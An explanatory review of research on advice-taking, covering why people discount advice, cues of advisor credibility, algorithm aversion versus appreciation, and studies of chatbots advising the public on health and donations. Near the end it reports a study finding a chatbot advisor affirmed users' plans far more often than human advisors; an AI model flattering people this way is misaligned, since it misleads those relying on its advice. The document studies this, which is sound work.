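| 4. Switched answers, with instructions to respond quickly | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In every experiment, people favoured whichever number they believed was theirs. The real advice was always the correct answer, yet people moved only about a fifth of the way toward it.

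People gave their own disguised answers somewhat more weight than real advice in the first three experiments, so their original reasons may have had some effect. Trouche and colleagues prefer to explain this by repetition, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. The disguised answers received the most weight in the first experiment, where they were familiar and the real advice was not.

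These experiments show that people can discount advice without access to their own reasons, but reasons may matter more in other settings than the results suggest. People who don't notice that someone has changed their answer probably had few reasons for it. A doctor who has spent an hour on a diagnosis would presumably notice if someone changed it.

Another version of the theory holds that people invent reasons for whatever they think they believe. The fourth experiment tested this by asking participants to answer quickly, which should have reduced discounting by leaving less time to invent reasons. Discounting did not fall, but the test was weak because participants still took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds without the instruction.

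Discounting might also be a form of anchoring, in which a number that people have in mind pulls their later estimates toward it. Trouche and colleagues object that anchors usually lose their effect quickly, while people still discount advice after doing several other tasks. They also cite an experiment by Harvey and Harries in which people combined forecasts from four advisors. One of the four forecasts was either the participant's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the experimenters labelled it correctly or incorrectly. Participants gave it less weight only when it was someone else's and was labelled that way. When told that someone else's forecast was their own, they treated it as their own. A simple anchor cannot explain this, because they had never produced that number.

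Having an opinion of one's own seems to strongly affect how people use advice. Soll and Mannes, in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining two other people's estimates. Both groups had received the same feedback about how accurate the estimates were. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found something similar when people estimated the calories in foods. Those who could not form an opinion before seeing other people's estimates used them in a largely unbiased way, and suspending judgement like this also increased accuracy. But a judge who never forms an independent view also loses the information that view would have contributed, which is a small loss for a layperson guessing calories but a larger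 one for a specialist.

Overconfidence, a third possible explanation, accounts for part of the discounting. Soll and Mannes asked judges to rate their own ability and their advisors', and the judges consistently overrated themselves. But according to Trouche and colleagues, the judges still discounted advice after the analysis adjusted for this overconfidence.

Trouche and colleagues also use their own data to argue against the idea that confidence in one's ability causes discounting. People who perform better usually think they perform better, so if this idea were right, the more accurate participants should have discounted more. Their second and third experiments showed no such relationship. Yaniv did find one, so the argument is not decisive.

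### Protection against bad advice

Trouche and colleagues favour a different kind of explanation, which they call vigilant conservatism. Other people, unlike our own perception and memory, sometimes have an interest in deceiving us, so it would make sense to prefer our own opinion by default and give advice more weight only when the advisor is clearly competent and honest or offers a good argument. This would explain why people discount advice even when they have no reasons for their own view. But the theory explains the purpose of discounting and is compatible with almost any mental process that produces it, so it is difficult to test. In the switching experiments, the evidence for it is mostly that the alternative explanations failed.

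Jaquiery's doctoral thesis makes the argument more precise with computer simulations in the chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*. Each population had 1,000 agents. Every agent made 60 estimates, received another agent's advice on each one, and combined the two using a fixed weight. Agents with smaller errors were more likely to pass their weight on to the next generation. After 100 generations, Jaquiery checked whether agents had come to favour their own estimates over the advice.

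Discounting evolved when advisors occasionally gave extreme answers on the wrong side of the truth. Jaquiery reports that misleading advice in 0.6–0.9% of cases was enough to produce weights on advice of 0.2–0.3, about what laboratory studies find. Discounting also evolved when advice was honest but about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates.

The direction of these results is convincing, but their size is hard to reconcile with the formula for the best weight. A misleading answer in the simulation missed the truth by three standard deviations more than an honest one, which makes its expected squared error about 15 times as large. If 0.9% of advice is misleading, the average squared error of all advice rises by only about 12%, and the best weight falls from 0.50 to 0.47. Roughly one piece of advice in seven would have to be misleading to bring the best weight down to 0.25. The simulations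 measured fitness by absolute error, which should make rare extreme mistakes matter even less. So occasional deception can justify some discounting, but deception would have to be fairly common to justify as much discounting as people show.

Jaquiery also tested whether people respond to the risk of deception. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis, participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. They read that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. To separate suspicion of the advisor from suspicion of a particular answer, Jaquiery compared only the answers that participants had rated as honest. Participants gave these answers a weight of 0.67 when they came from the supposedly honest advisor and 0.48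 when they came from the other. In a second experiment, which used two groups of advisors instead of two individuals, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44.

The samples were small (17 and 46 people after exclusions), and the statistical evidence in the second experiment did not reach Jaquiery's own threshold. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, found further support in an online game in which one player could see another's answer. When the players competed, they had a reason to give dishonest advice, and the advice had less influence.

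These results make it less likely that discounting is simply a reasoning error. Participants who know nothing about an advisor may apply the caution that serves them well with salespeople, rivals and careless acquaintances. This caution makes them less accurate in most laboratory studies, where the advice is an honest estimate. But Jaquiery's participants gave the advisor they trusted a weight above 0.5, which suggests that people start out cautious but can become less so.

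### What makes an advisor credible

Judges therefore need a way to decide whom to trust. Oktar (2025) cites work by Sperber and colleagues that reduces this decision to assessing the advisor's competence on the topic and the advisor's motives. Together these make up source credibility. Judges can rarely observe either directly, so they rely on cues, some much more reliable than others.

Stated expertise is the simplest cue, and Bailey and colleagues' results show that people respond to it, but not strongly enough. In an experiment by Soll and Mannes that the thesis describes, participants estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game, with advice that was better than, equal to or worse than their own estimates. They gave the most weight to advice from the better advisors and the least to advice from the worse ones. Even with the better advisors, they gave their own estimates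 more than half the weight.

An advisor's track record is more informative than their title, provided the judge learns how the advice turned out. Collins and Kruschke (2011) found that when people had only advice to go on, they learned which advisors were reliable much as they learn which clouds predict rain. But when people also had other evidence, they did not show blocking, the normal tendency to ignore a second predictor that adds nothing to a good one they already have. People may therefore keep listening to an advisor who only repeats what the evidence already shows.

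Most judge-advisor experiments give no feedback, and in everyday life feedback often arrives late or never. Without it, people have to judge an advisor by something other than accuracy, such as how far the advisor agrees with them, which is easy to observe. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, note the argument that people who keep seeking advice that confirms their opinions help to create echo chambers.

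### The advisor's confidence

Confidence is a particularly influential cue because almost any advisor can display it. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that judges trusted confident advisors more and were more likely to follow their advice. This is reasonable if advisors are more confident when they are more likely to be right. For example, if an advisor is right 90% of the time when they say they are certain and 60% of the time when they say they are guessing, their stated confidence helps the judge decide when to follow their advice.

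But people also favor advisors who are more confident than their accuracy justifies. Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to compare hypothetical financial advisors who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer an advisor who gave extreme probabilities to one whose moderate probabilities matched the results better. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. This preference gives advisors who compete for clients an incentive to sound surer than they are.

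The main check on this incentive is that confident advisors lose more credibility when people catch them in a mistake. Tenney and colleagues studied this with witnesses in legal cases. Confident witnesses were more credible at first, but an error damaged their credibility more if they had been sure of the mistaken statement. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people care about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, when they have the information to judge it.

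The two findings are compatible. In the witness experiments, people learned about a specific confident mistake, which is easy to recognise. To see that a financial advisor is overconfident, clients have to compare many probabilities with outcomes, and few do. The penalty is therefore probably weakest for forecasters and other experts whose mistakes take years to appear or are easy to explain away.

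Even honest confidence is hard to interpret, because people express it differently. One advisor's "fairly sure" may mean 60% and another's 90%. Jaquiery simulated this too, with agents who were equally skilled and honest but expressed confidence on different scales. Discounting still evolved, because agents kept misreading how sure their advisors were. Two experiments in the thesis found no evidence that people trusted advice more when they were familiar with the advisor's confidence, though familiarity should make that confidence easier to interpret. Jaquiery suspects that the design of the experiments was at fault.

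### Distance, difficulty and price

Judges also use the advice itself to decide whether the advisor is credible. If the advice is far from their own answer, they often assume the advisor is the one who is badly wrong. In Yaniv's second study, 48 students saw advice that was near their first estimate, at an intermediate distance or far from it. The more knowledgeable half gave the advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively. The less knowledgeable half hardly discounted it, and their weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49 showed no clear pattern with distance.

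That difference is fairly sensible. When someone who knows a subject well hears a wildly different answer from a random student, the student is probably wrong, but someone who knows little can't assume that. Discounting very different answers would be harmful if the advisor were an expert, because the advice that differs most from a layperson's opinion could also correct the largest mistakes.

Judging advice by its distance from one's own opinion is a bigger problem when there are several advisors. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave students two, four or eight opinions on the dates of historical events. The students tended to drop the opinions furthest from their own, which the researchers call egocentric trimming. Dropping the opinions furthest from the group's consensus would have worked better.

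For example, suppose a judge dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and four advisors say 1860, 1865, 1870 and 1900. The judge is likely to keep 1900 and drop 1860, but the consensus suggests that 1900 and the judge's own 1905 are the outliers. (The canal opened in 1869.)

People also give their advisors about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight, according to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the judge should give their own opinion one-third of the weight with two advisors, one-fifth with four and one-ninth with eight. Discounting advice therefore loses more accuracy as more good opinions become available.

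People give advice more weight when a task is difficult and less when they know more about the subject. According to a summary of experiments published by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, people gave advice too much weight on difficult tasks and too little on easy ones. The proposed reason is that people underestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate others on easy ones. But a task that is hard for the judge is often hard for the advisor too, so a judge who is struggling should look for an advisor with special knowledge rather than rely more on someone who is struggling just as much.

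Some cues that affect how people weight advice have little or nothing to do with accuracy. Gino (2008) found that people gave more weight to advice they had paid for than to free advice of the same quality. She attributed this to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to keep using something because one has already spent money on it. Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure over findings of data manipulation in other papers, which she disputes, so an independent replication would be valuable. Outside the laboratory, price may be some indication of accuracy, since clients would eventually stop paying a consultant who was always wrong.

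*Trust is a two way street* (2025) argues that people may rely more on advisors who show trust in them, even though this trust has no obvious connection to the accuracy of the advice. A doctor who treats a patient as a capable adult may therefore be more persuasive than an equally good doctor who does not.

### Real experts

Almost none of these experiments involved a real expert talking to a client. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, judges dealt with the advisor through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets and met the advisor face to face in only two. Often the "expert" was only a label on a screen. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which exchanging arguments reduced discounting, so experiments that provide only a number probably overstate how much people discount advice from an expert who can explain it.

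In other ways, laboratory experiments may overstate advisors' influence. Participants usually have no stake in their first answer, whereas a manager may have defended a plan in public. Most research also starts after the judge has received advice, as *Seeking advice* points out. Most of the studies come from Western countries, as *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* notes, although Bailey and colleagues found no effect of individualism in the countries they could compare.

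Looking only at a person's single best estimate can also miss much of the effect of advice. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes this estimate from the probabilities the person assigns to all the possible answers. If a builder confirms a homeowner's $4,000 estimate for a repair, the homeowner has no reason to change it, but may become much surer that the repair will not cost $8,000. The weight of advice is undefined here because the advice matches the initial estimate, even though the advice could change how much money the homeowner sets aside.

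In many expert consultations, the expert and the client aren't estimating the same thing. Yaniv cites Kessler's 1989 review of genetic counselling as evidence that discounting occurs in professional settings. In that review, the best predictor of people's reproductive decisions after counselling was what they had intended beforehand. But a couple can fully accept a counsellor's estimate of a 25% risk and still decide to have a child, because the decision also depends on what they want. Their unchanged plans would be evidence of discounting only if their estimate of the risk had also stayed the same.

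## Experiments that compare algorithms with human advisors

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of 20 studies that compared people's predictions with those of simple formulas. These formulas combine a few facts about a case, such as test scores and grades, by a fixed rule, whereas a clinician looks at the same case and forms an opinion. Meehl found that the formulas were better at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that algorithms outperformed people by about 10% on average.

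Logg and colleagues trace the first scholarly mention of distrust of algorithms to the discussion section of Meehl's book, which describes experts' scepticism about the finding that formulas predicted better than they did. If the formulas were better, this scepticism was leading to worse decisions about patients and applicants, so psychologists looked for its causes. They suggested that people distrust formulas because they want perfect forecasts, because a formula cannot learn from experience, or because it reduces a person to a number.

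For decades the evidence for these ideas was mostly anecdotal. One exception was a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. But an expert who rejects a formula is also defending their own judgement, so the anecdotes could not show whether experts distrusted algorithms or would have been just as unwilling to listen to a colleague.

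### Early experiments with expert labels

Some experiments give everyone the same advice and change only its stated source. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues did this with stock price forecasts in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009). Two groups received the same predicted prices, each with a range around it. One group read that the forecasts came from a human expert, and the other that they came from a statistical method. The group with the expert label adjusted their own forecasts further toward the advice.

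An earlier experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006) had a similar result. Participants imagined being patients and followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer.

Other early experiments found the opposite. In 1998 Dijkstra and colleagues gave people logic problems and an argument for one answer. People agreed with the argument more when they thought it came from an "expert system", a program built to imitate a specialist's reasoning, than from a human. In a follow-up, participants kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes.

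### After people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people are willing to use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. They tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of the studies, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and essay quality. In the other two, they ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information.

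In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to see a series of the model's forecasts with the true results, the human's forecasts with the results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus for accuracy. The human was usually the participant, but in the last study it was an earlier participant. In the remaining study, everyone saw both forecasters' results.

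The model was more accurate than the humans in every study. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Those who saw both the model's and the humans' results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

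The size of the effect varied across studies. The correlation between seeing both forecasters' results and rejecting the model, calculated from the reported test statistics, was about 0.38 in the first MBA study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's advantage was much larger. In the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human. People might therefore keep using an algorithm after seeing its mistakes if it is good enough.

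People who lost confidence in the model were also learning something true about it. The table shows how often participants in the first study expected each forecaster to come within five percentiles of the right answer.

| Forecaster | Estimate by people who saw no results | Estimate by people who saw only that forecaster's results | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 28% | 18% |
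| The participant | 37% | 27% | 14% |

Both estimates started far too high and then fell toward the correct values. People who saw both forecasters' results still thought the model was slightly more likely to be close (37%) than they were (32%). A mistaken belief that the human is more accurate therefore can't fully explain the aversion. In the larger airline study, the effect also appeared among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

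Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive human mistakes more easily than an algorithm's. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who saw its results, while people who saw their own results lost little confidence in themselves. But when the human was another participant, confidence in that person also fell significantly, from 3.11 to 2.79, while confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86. Some of the leniency seems to be toward oneself rather than toward humans in general.

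Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This is a sensible reason to forgive a human error, but it was a poor one here because the human would have had to improve a great deal to match the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts a little.

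The 2015 paper introduced the term "algorithm aversion", and other researchers soon cited it as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues object that the paper doesn't show this, because before seeing any results, its participants either preferred the model or were indifferent.

### More weight for the algorithm

Logg and colleagues gave participants identical advice labelled as human or algorithmic, with no feedback on the advisor's accuracy. People often lack such feedback outside the laboratory because many forecasts take years to check. In every experiment in the table, participants gave more weight to the advice labelled as algorithmic.

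| Task | Human advisor | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a stranger's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's chart position | Average of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether someone would like a possible date | Average of 48 participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a stranger's weight from a photograph | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

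They also showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict its result. On average, these researchers expected the opposite of algorithm appreciation, predicting that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

People can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight, so algorithm appreciation does not necessarily mean over-reliance. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person chosen at random out of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. Logg and colleagues argue that the right weights were about 0.5 and 1. By that standard, participants underweighted the person by 0.26 and the algorithm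 by 0.66.

### The judge's own opinion and expertise

People may prefer an algorithm less strongly when the alternative is their own judgement rather than a stranger's. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, using the airline task from the aversion studies but without showing anyone past results. Among people choosing whether the algorithm's estimate or another participant's would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. The lower figure therefore seems to be due more to people's confidence in themselves than to doubt about the algorithm.

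In the last MBA study on algorithm aversion, participants saw the same forecasts and results as people in the first, but chose between the model and one of those earlier people. Seeing both forecasters' results correlated with rejecting the model at 0.23, compared with 0.38 when people chose between the model and their own forecasts. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people are most averse to an algorithm that would replace them.

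Professionals have more reason than most to trust their own judgement. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. For the three events, the human advice and the algorithm's advice were the same number, the average forecast from a forecasting tournament.

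The public gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.30 typical of advice research, so they seem to have been averse to advice in general rather than to algorithms in particular.

Ignoring advice apparently made the professionals' forecasts somewhat less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the public did better when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. However, this result depends on only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they came on 29 December, two days before the deadline. The public's advantage under the algorithm label was statistically clear (p < 0.001), but the evidence that the label changed the gap between the groups was weaker (p = 0.042). With so few events, the evidence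 that professionals discount advice heavily is stronger than the evidence that doing so made their forecasts less accurate.

### Subjective and difficult tasks

The kind of task could also explain why experiments disagree. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) argue that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to require intuition. People in their studies thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. These were opinions about who would do the job better, not responses to actual advice.

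Castelo and colleagues also measured behaviour by comparing the share of people who clicked on online advertisements offering advice from either an algorithm or a human advisor. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketers, gives the results.

| Advice offered | Clicks for the human advisor | Clicks for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dating | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.8% | 1.6% |

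The human advisor was four times as popular as the algorithm for dating advice, but the two were about equally popular for financial advice. The people who saw the advertisements knew nothing about either advisor's record. Clicks measure whether people seek advice, not whether they follow it. Someone might also avoid an algorithmic dating service because it sounds unromantic, without doubting that it would find a good match.

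In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues varied how they described the task of predicting a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The gap nearly disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) when participants had also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. Whether people see a task as subjective therefore depends partly on its description. According to Boston University's summary, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people were also more likely to click on the algorithmic dating advertisement when it described dating as a matter for quantifiable data.

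Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, studied task difficulty instead. In three experiments with about 1,500 people in total, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and estimated again. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

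Participants gave the algorithm more weight in all three experiments. In the first, the difference was about 0.11 on easy photographs. The algorithm's advantage was 0.036 to 0.038 larger on hard photographs. This increase was consistent but small. If someone first guesses 100 people and the advice is 200, the increase moves their final answer by about four people. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect, so difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the wider disagreement.

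In their third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. The wrong advice lowered the weight people gave the crowd by 0.11 and the weight they gave the algorithm by a little more than 0.14. This is a milder version of the finding that people punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes. But the extra penalty was smaller than the algorithm's initial advantage, so people still gave its wrong answers slightly more weight than the crowd's equally wrong ones.

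### How much of the conflict disappears

The results seem to contradict each other mostly because the experiments tested different things. The next table groups the main results by what each experiment compared the algorithm with and by whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

| Alternative to the algorithm | People know only the label or description | People have seen the algorithm's errors |
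|---|---|---|
| The judge's own estimate | 66% choose the algorithm (Logg and colleagues) | People choose the algorithm less often, and usually choose themselves (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
| Another layperson or a crowd | 88% choose the algorithm, and its advice receives more weight (Logg and colleagues; Bogert and colleagues) | People choose the algorithm less often than before (Dietvorst and colleagues) |
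| A human expert | The expert's advice receives more weight (Önkal and colleagues) | None of these experiments |

The papers that named algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation hardly conflict. The first studied how people respond to an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and the second studied how they respond beforehand. Both included choices made without any record of performance, and their results for those choices are similar.

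Some findings still conflict. Dijkstra's participants continued to prefer the expert system after seeing it make mistakes, so seeing errors does not always produce aversion. The results on romantic attraction conflict more directly. People gave an algorithm's advice more weight in one experiment but avoided advertisements for algorithmic advice in another. This may be because the first experiment asked people to predict whether a stranger would enjoy a date, which has a right answer, while the second offered advice about their own love lives, which is personal. But none of these studies compared the two directly.

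A more recent paper, *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, reports that human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisors were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied and people could see how accurate each one was. This suggests that people prefer human advice when they have no better basis for choosing. That conflicts with the appreciation experiments, in which people who had only a label to judge by preferred the algorithm.

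### An algorithm against a human expert

Of the five main sets of experiments described here, only the 2009 stock study gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. The others compared algorithms with the participants themselves, with other participants or with crowds, or measured opinions and clicks. In the national security study, the experts received advice rather than gave it. The closest that study came to testing expert advice was giving lay people the average forecast from a tournament, which is quite different from the opinion of a named specialist.

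In both older experiments that used an expert label, participants favoured the human. This is consistent with the rest of the evidence, since people also give human experts more weight than human strangers. People could rank an algorithm above a stranger and below a doctor based on how competent each seems, without being averse or attracted to algorithms as such.

But two experiments, one with stock forecasts and one with imagined surgery, are too few to establish that order for advice in general. They also can't show whether participants were mistaken, since people may have disliked statistical methods or reasonably expected an expert to know more. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes the first explanation, a preference, from the second, a belief about ability. In its experiment, people rated answers to economic questions and received varying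 information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

### What a change of label can show

Swapping labels isolates the effect of people's beliefs about the source, but that effect depends on what people take the label to mean. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, equations or calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. These people were imagining something like Meehl's formulas. Someone who reads "AI" today is more likely to think of a chatbot, which may seem more capable than a formula but also more likely to make things up. The weights from 2019 may therefore not apply to advice labeled "AI".

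Label experiments usually give participants only a number, which leaves out most of what a person receives from a modern AI advisor. A large language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, respond to objections and adapt its tone to the person asking. It may also recommend something different from what a doctor would, and experiments that keep the advice identical exclude that difference.

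## Experiments with chatbots as advisors to the public

Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, can explain and adapt their advice in conversation. Most earlier experiments did not include this kind of exchange. The same chatbot can also discuss subjects as different as skin rashes, pensions and marriage, whereas each of Meehl's formulas predicted a single outcome. This breadth makes the advice hard to weight, because a chatbot's accuracy on one subject is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

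Chatbot advice is also harder to study, because it varies between conversations and often contains no number from which to calculate how much weight people give it. Some researchers therefore show all participants the same fixed text, while others give up control over the advice and let participants talk to a real chatbot.

A chatbot may have much less influence when people read its advice as a fixed text than when they talk with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then gave them advice on five of the questions. In one experiment, some participants discussed each question with an LLM for up to five minutes, while others saw only a line stating which answer the LLM recommended. The fifth question was one the participant had answered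 correctly and confidently, and the researchers had the LLM recommend the wrong answer. Among people who had learned that the LLM was right about the first four, 67% switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 25% after reading only the recommendation.

### Medical advice with a label

Experiments that vary the stated source of medical advice use fixed texts. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two studies with a total of 2,280 people. Participants saw the same four exchanges, each with one patient question and one answer, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They read that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from an AI and a doctor together. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them.

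People who saw the AI label rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, but no harder to understand. In the first study, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the doctor label, which is a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the doctor label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

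In the second study, people were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought an AI had helped to write it. Reis and colleagues then offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label had no detectable effect on how many saved the link (19.3% with the doctor label and 18.5% with the AI label). Saving a link is a small commitment, and people could do it out of curiosity, so the result doesn't show that they would follow both sources equally. It does suggest that the AI label didn't put people off trying the service, despite the lower ratings.

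The label on advice may also matter less than its content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it was labeled as coming from a nurse instead of an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive had a larger effect. People similarly discount numerical estimates that are far from their own.

### Medical advice without a label

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to medical advice when they don't know who wrote it (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, answer them too. Four doctors graded the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into a more accurate group (56%) and a less accurate group (44%).

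When 98 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the doctors', they were right 50–53% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 96 people rated the answers without being told the source. The table gives their average ratings, from the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024).

| | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
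| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People judged the more accurate AI answers to be more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. Their ratings of the less accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers did not differ significantly. Their tendency to follow the advice also did not differ significantly between the three groups.

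The word "overtrust" in the title needs some qualification. An answer counted as less accurate if one doctor approved it and three marked it "maybe", so not every answer in that group was wrong. Some of the doctors' answers were also terse or garbled, and participants found them harder to understand. Other doctors, rating the answers without knowing the source, judged the AI's and the doctors' to be about equally accurate overall, so trusting the AI as much as these doctors was not obviously a mistake. The stronger evidence of a problem is that participants trusted the AI's less accurate answers almost as much as its more accurate ones.

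### Why the two medical results are compatible

Reis and colleagues showed people the same advice under different labels and found that they trusted it less when it was labeled as AI advice. Shekar and colleagues showed people unlabeled answers from AI and from doctors and found that they trusted the AI answers as much as the doctors' or more. The first study measured what people think of AI as a source, and the second measured how convincing the writing was. The results are compatible because people can prefer an AI's answer to a doctor's and still like it less once they know an AI wrote it.

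A further experiment by Shekar and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave 100 people the same mix of answers with randomly chosen labels. People trusted the more accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's than when they were labeled as an AI's. The label made little difference to most of the other ratings, so the bias against AI was limited.

Mental health clinicians showed a similar pattern in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. They couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's, but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Those ratings are harder to interpret, because the clinicians may have liked an answer first and then guessed that an expert wrote it.

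People who ask a chatbot for medical advice normally know that it is a chatbot, so both effects apply at once. In the experiment without labels, the more accurate AI answers scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on trust than the doctors' answers. This difference is slightly larger than the amount by which the AI label lowered ratings in the first study by Reis and colleagues. But the two experiments used different texts, scales and participants, so comparing them can't establish which effect would be stronger.

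### Live conversations with a chatbot or a person

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people talk with an advisor before making a decision about money. About 150 of the 572 participants served as the human advisors. The others were entered in a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers truthfully told everyone whether they would be chatting with an AI or a person.

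Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92 standard deviations). This implies that about 74% of the time, a random person who talked to the chatbot would give a higher rating than a random person who talked to a human advisor. Participants also found the chatbot more rational and its advice more convincing. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisors, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation.

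The chatbot was also more sycophantic than the human advisors. It affirmed what the person was doing or planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Outright challenges were rare from both the chatbot (0%) and the human advisors (3%). Participants who thought their advisor agreed with them and reassured them tended to find the advisor less manipulative.

Yet donations did not differ significantly. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The data do not rule out an effect of the chatbot. Compared with no advice, they are consistent with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

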